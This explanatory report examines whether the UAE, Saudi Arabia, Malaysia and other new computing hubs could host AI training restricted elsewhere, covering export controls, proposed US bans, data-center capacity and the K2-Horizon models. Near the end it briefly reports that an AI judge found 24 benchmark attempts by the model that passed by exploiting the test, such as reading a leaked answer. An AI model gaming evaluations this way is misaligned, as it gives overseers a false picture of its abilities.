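# Gulf states, Malaysia and other new computing hubs as possible havens for restricted AI training

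## What restricted AI training is and what a host country would need to attract it

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and several other countries are building large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Foreign companies use much of the capacity, and most of the chips are American and subject to US export rules. The US government already bars some companies from getting the best American chips, and some American legislators want to ban certain kinds of AI development. If one country forbids a kind of AI training, can the work move to Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore?

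Restricted AI work here means training or research that a law, licence condition or binding agreement prohibits for at least one developer in at least one place. A haven is a country where a developer can do such work at useful scale and without penalty. Forty chips are too few to make a country a haven, even if it has no AI law. A country with a hundred thousand chips is also not a haven if its supplier stops the next shipment on learning what ran on them.

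### Chips, training runs and weights

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. In a training run, a program has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for weeks or months. Further training usually follows, on tasks whose answers a person or a program can grade. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model or train it further. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

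Large training runs use AI chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, which do thousands of multiplications at once. Ordinary processors are far too slow. Engineers and legislators measure a run by its number of operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and laws repeatedly use the figure 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-managed run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take roughly 290,000 chip-days, or ten thousand chips for about a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the same chips for most of a year, or a hundred thousand of them for about a month.

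Each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips need about 14 megawatts, and a hundred thousand need about 140 megawatts, more than a hundred thousand American homes use on average. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the leading developers now train on larger clusters, so these numbers are only a guide to scale.

The chips constantly exchange intermediate results during a training run, so they normally sit in one building or a few closely linked ones. The people directing the run can be anywhere, because they can use the chips remotely. The model's weights are also easy to move, since a trillion of them take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The data center is the hardest part to move, and the host countries already have data centers or are building them.

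### Three kinds of restriction

The strongest restrictions today concern who may use a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has tightened them intermittently since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces this history. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a BIS export licence to send advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

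In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement covers such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance arose from the question of whether Chinese companies had obtained chips through units in countries like Malaysia. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended the licensing requirement to chips that a supplier knows will go into a data center renting significant computing power to these companies, wherever the data center is. BIS (2026) said it aimed to prevent circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

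All of these rules depend on who the customer is, so they cover a Chinese company training a harmless translation model but not an American company training a potentially dangerous model.

Other rules concern what a developer trains and on which data. In the United States, the current dispute is over copyright. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would declare that training on copyrighted works without permission is not fair use, the doctrine that allows some unauthorized copying. The White House believes such training is lawful but wants the courts to settle it, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. If the courts or Congress disallowed it, a country with looser copyright law would immediately have an advantage in attracting developers, since text moves across borders as easily as model weights do.

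The European Union's AI Act is harder to escape by moving, because its duties apply to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever they were trained. Every developer of such a model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A company that trained in Riyadh could avoid these duties only by giving up its European customers.

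Proposed bans on training itself go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would risk up to 20 years in prison, and companies would risk a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has staff and rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that "advanced" means trained on 10²⁵ operations or more.

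The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is low. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that many. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A country needs far less equipment to host a run just over 10²⁵ operations than to host the largest run anyone can afford, so a stricter ban increases the number of possible host countries.

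Other proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Representative Ro Khanna of California announced a bill in September that would ban it until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves it. The agency would also license training, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

Two California state senators followed with bills on 7 December. Jerry McNerney's would temporarily pause development of the technology. Josh Becker's would let the state's emergency services office limit frontier research, and restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, if progress threatened security or developers' control of their systems (The San Francisco Focal, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills*, 2026). Becker's limits include a cap on the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving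 labs could use for self-improvement, and the office would adjust the cap every quarter (The San Francisco Focal, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

### What is law in December 2026

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or any US state forbids a company to train a model because of its size or abilities. The Sanders–Casar bill didn't yet have a number on the day it was unveiled. Sanders's separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. It went to a Senate committee in March 2026. The California bills have only just started moving through the legislature.

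US states have passed milder laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish information about their safety practices. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, an announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Scott Wiener, presents it as a transparency requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of frontier AI legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills failed and those close to what the industry already does became law.

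Federal law might even loosen restrictions. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) rates it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thinks it would do net harm as written because of that override. The California proposals appear to be the kind of law the draft would override.

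Slowing down is otherwise voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A voluntary promise gives a company no reason to go abroad, because the company can break it at home.

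Restrictions on chips and their users are the only ones anyone can observe at scale, so Chinese developers' use of data centers in Southeast Asia is important evidence. Any claim about how developers would respond to a ban on training is a forecast.

### The objection that restrictions send the work abroad

Opponents of the bans predict that China would benefit from them. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said in ITIF (2026) that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." He said a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll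 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei also made his support for a slowdown depend on other countries, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). That condition may never be met. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive behind the September proposal for pacing conceded that the United States and China might not manage a verifiable limit.

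A stronger argument than any of these statements starts from the assumption that a dangerous system would endanger everyone, wherever its developer trained it. A national ban would then remove only the danger from work done within that country. If the work continues abroad, the banning country loses the economic benefit and can no longer monitor the work, since its inspectors have no right to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi. The developers most willing to leave may also be the least cautious. The banning country could try to stop them from leaving by withholding chips from host countries. Castro anticipated the problem with this in ITIF (2025), an earlier statement about chip controls: countries facing an ultimatum may choose whichever side offers uninterrupted supply, and at the time only the United States was threatening to cut them off. On this argument, a ban could leave the world with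 as much dangerous work as before, under worse supervision and on chips that Washington does not control.

This argument is serious, but it conflates two claims. Castro's remark about China concerns a rival that carries on at home with its own staff, which could be true even if no training run moved to another country. Relocation is the further claim that a developer under a ban, or its people, money and weights, would move abroad and do the forbidden work there. An agreement with Beijing would deal with the rival but leave the Gulf open to relocated training, and firm control of chips in the Gulf would do little about the rival.

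Whether relocation would avoid a restriction also depends on what the restriction applies to. A moratorium on building data centers applies to a place, so construction can go elsewhere. But if a cap limits the share of computing power a company can devote to self-improvement, a firm that stays in California might gain nothing by renting chips in Johor, because the cap applies to the company. Sanders and Casar clearly anticipated evasion, since their bill would penalize attempts to "circumvent" the pause and make export controls part of an international effort against superintelligence.

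Some would-be beneficiaries are outside the Gulf and Southeast Asia. *America's AI backlash won't help Britain* (Dacombe, 2026) describes British technology optimists who hope an American crackdown might give their country an edge. Dacombe thinks they shouldn't count on it, because the tough talk after the November midterm elections falls well short of a halt.

### Six conditions for a haven

If Congress banned a certain training run, an American company that wanted to do it abroad would need at least ten thousand recent chips that were already in the host country or on their way, and not promised to another customer. It would also need enough electricity and building space to run them. Money alone wouldn't provide these quickly, because a large grid connection can take years, so a company in a hurry would have to find a site that was already running or close to it.

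Restricted training needs skilled people, or some means of doing without them. Large clusters break often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Researchers also have to decide what to train and notice when a run is going wrong. Many can do this remotely, but anyone who stays in the country that banned the training is still subject to its courts. AI systems could take over part of the work, which is the practice that Becker's bill would let California restrict. As these systems improve, a host's shortage of engineers will matter less.

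The fourth requirement is model weights and training methods. A developer starting from a strong existing model is far ahead of one starting from scratch, and unpublished training techniques can save a great deal of computing. A US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish them) trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights.

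Yet a company planning to take its best model abroad could not rely on the absence of a general rule, because the US government had shown that it could act against a single model. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos over safety concerns, then let some "trusted" US firms have it two weeks later (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). By the end of the month the Commerce Department had lifted its export limits on Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

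The fifth requirement is a host country whose law permits the training and whose government wants the project enough to resist pressure. Even if there is no ban when the run begins, the government can pass one later or sign an agreement with the country that has banned the work.

Last, the chip supplier must not object, which in practice means Nvidia and the US government behind it. Chip licences can carry conditions on use. Under a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), some applicants must list remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized ones. An objection affects future shipments and the operator's expectations about them, but it doesn't switch off installed chips, so it may come too late to interrupt a training run that takes a month. But a host that loses its future supply has been penalized, so by definition it is no longer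 a haven.

A developer can often tolerate a partial shortage in one of these conditions. With half the chips, for example, it can train for twice as long. But it can't make up for a missing condition with a surplus of another, so extra electricity or a friendly government can't replace missing chips. The run needs all six conditions at once, which makes its chances worse than they look when each condition is considered separately. If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of being met, all six would be met only about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). The true figure would probably be higher because the conditions aren't independent. A single American licence, for instance, can settle both the chips and the supplier's consent. But the figure can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely condition.

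## How much computing power the Gulf states and other new hosts are building

A developer that wanted to move a banned training run to the Gulf in December 2026 would have found little of the region's planned computing capacity ready. The United Arab Emirates had just finished the first two buildings of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts (5,000 megawatts). Those two buildings can hold about 100,000 current Nvidia chips, enough for a bigger training run than Grok 4's, the largest by published estimates of any model released in 2025. Saudi Arabia had announced even more capacity, but most of it was still at the stage of contracts and early groundwork.

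The usual measure of a site's size is IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, not counting cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. About four in five of the estimates in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40 percent to IT power. Companies often don't say whether their megawatt figures include these overheads, so a developer's "100 megawatts" could mean about 70 megawatts of IT power.

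Announcements also mix targets, signed deals and finished buildings. In early December 2026 the two largest programs in the Gulf stood roughly as follows.

| Stage | UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | Humain, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5,000 MW | 3,000 MW by 2030, 6,600 MW by 2034 |
| Financed | About $30 billion budgeted for the first 1,000 MW; state of financing unclear | Loans toward chips for about 25 MW and grid connections for up to 1,000 MW |
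| Under construction | First 1,000 MW, in stages | 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea |
| Buildings finished | 200 MW | Up to 100 MW due by mid-2026; opening unclear |
| Chips running | None as of 23 November | Unclear |

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati governments announced the campus in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) records the ground-breaking for one gigawatt of the planned five and names the Emirati AI company G42 as leader of a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother, so a developer negotiating with G42 is more or less negotiating with the state.

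The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on six people familiar with the plans. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are G42's partners. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the site to receive Nvidia's GB300 systems.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, listed no operating capacity at the site and projected 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028. The evidence for those dates was thin. Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built structures, with no clear sign of a third. Epoch judged the pace of construction by comparing the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year behind schedule.

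The projection seems to have been about right for the first two buildings. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that they were complete, while the 100-megawatt center in Ajman was still to come. Once a building is finished, the operator has to install the chips, connect them and find the faulty ones before anyone can start a long training run.

Epoch thinks that G42 will probably own the chips that supply this capacity and OpenAI will use them. Another developer could use some of it only if OpenAI gave up part of its share or G42 took part back, so OpenAI is the American company best placed to move a training run to Abu Dhabi.

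Smaller Emirati projects keep appearing. The trade publication MEED reported on 7 December, in *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026), that Centix Global AI had signed a framework agreement for the initial scheme. So far the project has only been announced.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI plans into one company, Humain. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51 percent and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. S&P Global puts Humain's sites near Riyadh and Dammam at 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 and says the company aims to handle about 6 percent of the world's AI workload.

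Present capacity is far smaller. The best national figures come from the Saudi communications ministry, as reported in IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a paid newswire article that is more skeptical than most. Saudi data centers had 68 megawatts in operation in 2021, 440 at the end of 2025 and 467 in the first quarter of 2026. The last figure is spread across more than 60 data centers of every kind, averaging less than 8 megawatts each, so most of that capacity is probably useless for a large training run.

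In November 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, gave a goal of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, more than the Saudi government's target of 1.5 gigawatts for the whole country. A year later, the company had raised its goal to 3 gigawatts.

Humain planned its first AI sites in Riyadh and Dammam. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that they would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts, and that Saudi regulators had approved the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips. Whether the sites opened on time is unclear.

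Construction has begun at Oxagon, the industrial zone of the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt are building 100 megawatts of data centre capacity as part of a 360-megawatt project, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW*. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) puts the eventual campus at 1.5 gigawatts. The first customer is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, which signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 megawatts. Operations are due to start in the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

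Other sites are further behind. In October Humain was still inviting bids for a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, with an option to double its capacity. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion. By September Humain had chosen an infrastructure contractor for a planned 6-gigawatt campus, on terms that bring the contractor in early, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

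Humain has also signed deals with a string of foreign companies:

- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in November 2025 to develop data centers with Humain, including one of more than 500 megawatts.
- Together AI, an American cloud company, agreed to a partnership that includes a new 250-megawatt data center, as Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* reported.
- Amazon Web Services (AWS) is to provide 50 megawatts for Humain by 2028, according to Rijo (2026), in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*.
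- Nvidia and Humain plan up to 84 megawatts, with the first chips arriving from late 2026. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of them, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

Adding these figures up could overstate the total, because one company's megawatts may be part of a site that Humain has announced separately. The xAI deal matters most for relocation. According to the partners' announcement, in Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, the data centers will train frontier models as well as run them, and will be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. If they are built as described, an American developer will have a training site in Saudi Arabia before any ban exists, so it will not need to find one afterwards.

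The money committed so far is modest compared with these plans. On 8 November the state's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loan agreements with Humain worth up to $667 million, the first under a January framework for 250 megawatts. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on a technology blog, up to $293 million is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

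Epoch's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out to about $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that rate, Humain's 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion. The Aramco transaction involved contributions of 9.9 billion riyals, about $2.6 billion, for future investments. In September Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion more from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain won't have to raise the whole sum, since some customers will bring their own chips, which are the largest cost. But the 3 gigawatts then depend on customers who haven't signed yet.

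### Other hosts, and the American sites

Malaysia is ahead of both Gulf states in large AI sites, with 473 megawatts at a single data center in Johor by Epoch AI's estimate. Most other aspiring hosts have built less. Kazakhstan has had a national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, since July 2025. Its advertised speed is 2×10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, which a thousand H100s could match. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should reach about 250 times that speed.

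The big projects announced in Qatar, India and Brazil in late 2025 were still investment plans at the time. A subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield planned a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture. Google planned a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and TikTok planned a large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará. Sums like these usually cover several years of spending and don't show how many chips a developer could rent in a particular month.

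The largest American sites are far bigger. In September 2026 the largest in operation was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI put it at 946 megawatts of IT power. In early November Epoch AI ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts, but by the end of the month it ranked Colossus 2 first again at 1,246. The 300-megawatt increase at Colossus 2 since September is larger than all the capacity finished at the Abu Dhabi campus.

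Stargate UAE will probably not catch up with the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued until January 2028, the largest site would have about two and a half times the capacity that Epoch projects for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The construction Epoch can see points to a somewhat smaller gap, at least in power. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

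### What 200 megawatts can train

A haven doesn't need as much computing power as Memphis, however. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could support a training run that is large compared with the limits legislators have proposed.

A site's power capacity can be used to estimate how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its estimates, lists both power and chip counts for some sites that use Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300 systems. Meta's Aiken site has 58,300 B300s and 129 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip. The latest expansion of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, added 100,800 chips and 206 megawatts, or 2.0 kilowatts per chip. These figures include each chip's share of the power for servers and networking. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts supports 100,000 chips.

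The next step is speed. Epoch counts capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100, and a B300 comes to about 2.5 of them. At 16-bit precision, that is about 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second for each B300. (Epoch's own estimate for the 200 megawatts is 253,000 H100-equivalents, which fits.) A run of 90 days lasts 7.8 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed on average, the total is:

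100,000 chips × 2.5×10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.8×10²⁶ operations

This assumes that the 200 megawatts are all IT power, that every chip works on the same run for the full 90 days, and that the 40 percent already allows for breakdowns. If the 200 megawatts included cooling, the result could fall to about 5.6×10²⁶. A developer that did most of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision could roughly double the result, though not every training method works at that precision.

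Humain's plans imply fewer chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips. But part of the order is for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which probably use more power per chip and also do more work. The total computing power available for a training run therefore need not fall in proportion to the number of chips.

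*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch's training estimates, lists Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶ operations, GPT-4.5 at 4×10²⁶ and GPT-5 at 6×10²⁵. The run in Abu Dhabi would use about 1.5 times as many operations as Grok 4 and 12 times as many as GPT-5. But those models are all from 2025. Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 4.6×10²⁷ operations in the same 90 days, nearly six times as many as the Abu Dhabi run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, projected that the largest run two years later might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, ten times what the two Abu Dhabi buildings will hold. A developer limited to those buildings would be about a generation behind the largest runs, unless it had better methods.

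If a ban applied at 10²⁵ operations, the line at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development, the Gulf would have enough equipment to break it as soon as the first clusters were running. At 40 percent of peak, the 100,000 chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so they would pass 10²⁵ in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in under twelve days. Even the 25 megawatts in Humain's chip loan would be enough to pass 10²⁵ in a little over nine days. If the ban applied only to the very largest runs, the Gulf would not have enough equipment until about 2028, and perhaps not then.

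### Why these countries are building

Saudi Arabia is trying to export computing power as it exports oil. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026), DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, says he expects the kingdom to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years because of its energy, connectivity and geography. His company has an obvious interest in the forecast. Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to shorten construction times at its $1 billion data center in Neom.

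Both countries are well placed to power the data centers, at least in generating capacity. IT Business Net calculates that Saudi Arabia's 2030 target of 1.5 gigawatts would use about 3.7 percent of the electricity its grid now delivers, and Humain's 6.6 gigawatts about 16 percent. The strain would be greater in the UAE, where the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

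Delivering power to a site is harder than generating it. Each new data center needs a grid connection and usually a bigger substation, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. This explains why Humain borrowed more for the grid than for chips. The delay also favors the state companies that asked for connections first. A foreign developer arriving after a ban would have to rent from G42, Humain or one of their tenants.

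Because the projects are state-owned, they can run for years before they make money. Both governments also have plenty of empty land. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometers, a site few cities could offer. Both also want economies that will still work when oil and gas bring in less, which Al-Eqtisadiah describes as a central purpose of these projects.

A government that has spent billions on half-empty data centers will be tempted by any customer who pays. But Humain and G42 are seeking the largest American companies as long-term tenants, and a government that sheltered a banned training run might lose them. That risk probably outweighs the temptation while the data centers are mostly unbuilt and their future tenants are mostly American.

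### War damage and physical risk

Data centers in the Gulf became targets in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AWS's website still listed cloud services in the region as disrupted in September, which supports the account of serious damage.

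These were commercial cloud sites. Reuters reported no strike on Stargate UAE, but in April Iran's armed forces issued a video identifying it as a potential target, with a map of its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

Emirati officials have since been revising the plans for the campus. Four of Reuters's sources said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase should go ahead on the original site with added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and equipment to jam or intercept drones and missiles. The most sensitive facilities might go inside mountains in the north and northeast. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the new plan was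 to completion or how it would affect costs and dates.

State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and Humain says its plans are on schedule. The two finished buildings in December are better evidence of progress than the companies' assurances.

The effect on insurance is harder to establish. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of a $30 billion cluster has to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself. Gulf governments can carry more of that risk than most private owners, but foreign companies that put their own chips in these buildings may want a guarantee. It isn't clear what insurers now charge for such sites.

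A missile strike is a smaller risk to a developer planning a single training run than to the data center's owner, because the developer needs the site for perhaps 90 days. Training programs regularly save a copy of the model's weights, which the developer can keep in another country. If a missile destroyed the chips, the developer could then spend months looking for others, but would still have the partly trained model.

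Dispersal may matter more than the strikes. Splitting a large training run between distant sites makes it slower and more expensive, though engineers can reduce the loss. If the UAE keeps the first gigawatt together and scatters the other four, Stargate UAE may remain the country's largest single cluster. The total would still be five gigawatts, which is fine for serving customers or for many medium-sized runs, but less useful for one enormous run.

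The war has also made the Gulf governments dependent on Washington for missile defense as well as chips. The UAE relies heavily on American interceptors against Iranian missiles, and a large new campus beside an air base will need more of them. An Emirati government asked to host work that the United States had banned would have to consider both forms of dependence.

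## The AI models and research teams of the host countries

The United Arab Emirates has people who can train a large AI model from scratch. Saudi Arabia has shown much less of this ability. Humain bought its most ambitious Arabic model from a Chinese company. Malaysia's published results are limited. Even the Emirati training runs are small compared with what the two new buildings in Abu Dhabi could support. The largest run behind the country's 2026 flagship family used roughly a hundredth of the computing that went into Grok 4.

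### K2-Horizon

The strongest model developed in any of these countries comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models released six models called K2-Horizon on 3 September 2026, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), published on a German AI site. The models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, or weights, and are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights.

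The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the training in unusual detail. The flagship uses only about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one), so training takes much less computation. The team started from random weights and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted toward the attempts that score well, separately for five kinds of work and merged the results. The last stage used 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

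A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, so the flagship's training took about:

6 × 23.6 billion parameters × 17.3 trillion tokens ≈ 2.5×10²⁴ operations

The rule leaves out the reinforcement learning, the work lost when the run went wrong, and the extra computation for very long documents, so the true figure is somewhat higher. A thousand Nvidia H200s, the chip the team used, could do 2.5×10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. The 100,000 chips that the Abu Dhabi buildings can hold would take about seven hours.

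A 32-billion-parameter model in the family took more compute to train than the flagship. It uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on 24 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.7×10²⁴ operations. Training all six models took about 9.4×10²⁴ operations, so a ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would have allowed every one of them.

The team's recovery from repeated failures in the training run is some of the best evidence of local skill. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss (its prediction error) jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the latest saved copy didn't help, because the error kept spiking at nearly the same place. Engineers eventually got past it by going back more than 3,000 steps. The problem returned later, and the run restarted from one saved copy more than 40 times before they went back to an earlier one. In all, the team restarted the main training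 run 40 times from a copy older than the latest.

A team that can train a 375-billion-parameter model has skills that a company renting out buildings doesn't need. But a run of this size needs a few thousand chips at most. Nobody in the Gulf has shown that they can keep 100,000 chips working on one model, a scale at which hardware failures would be many times more frequent.

### The distance to the leading models

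On practical tasks K2-Horizon is close behind good Chinese and American models. On hard science it is much weaker. These are the percentage scores in the *K2-Horizon* report:

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (China) | MiniMax M3 (China) | GPT-5.6 Terra (US) | Claude Sonnet 5 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (multi-step tool use) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
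| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

The comparison favors K2-Horizon because the table omits Anthropic's more powerful Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also had an AI judge check the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that passed. The judge flagged 24 for exploiting the test, for instance by reading a leaked answer. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9.

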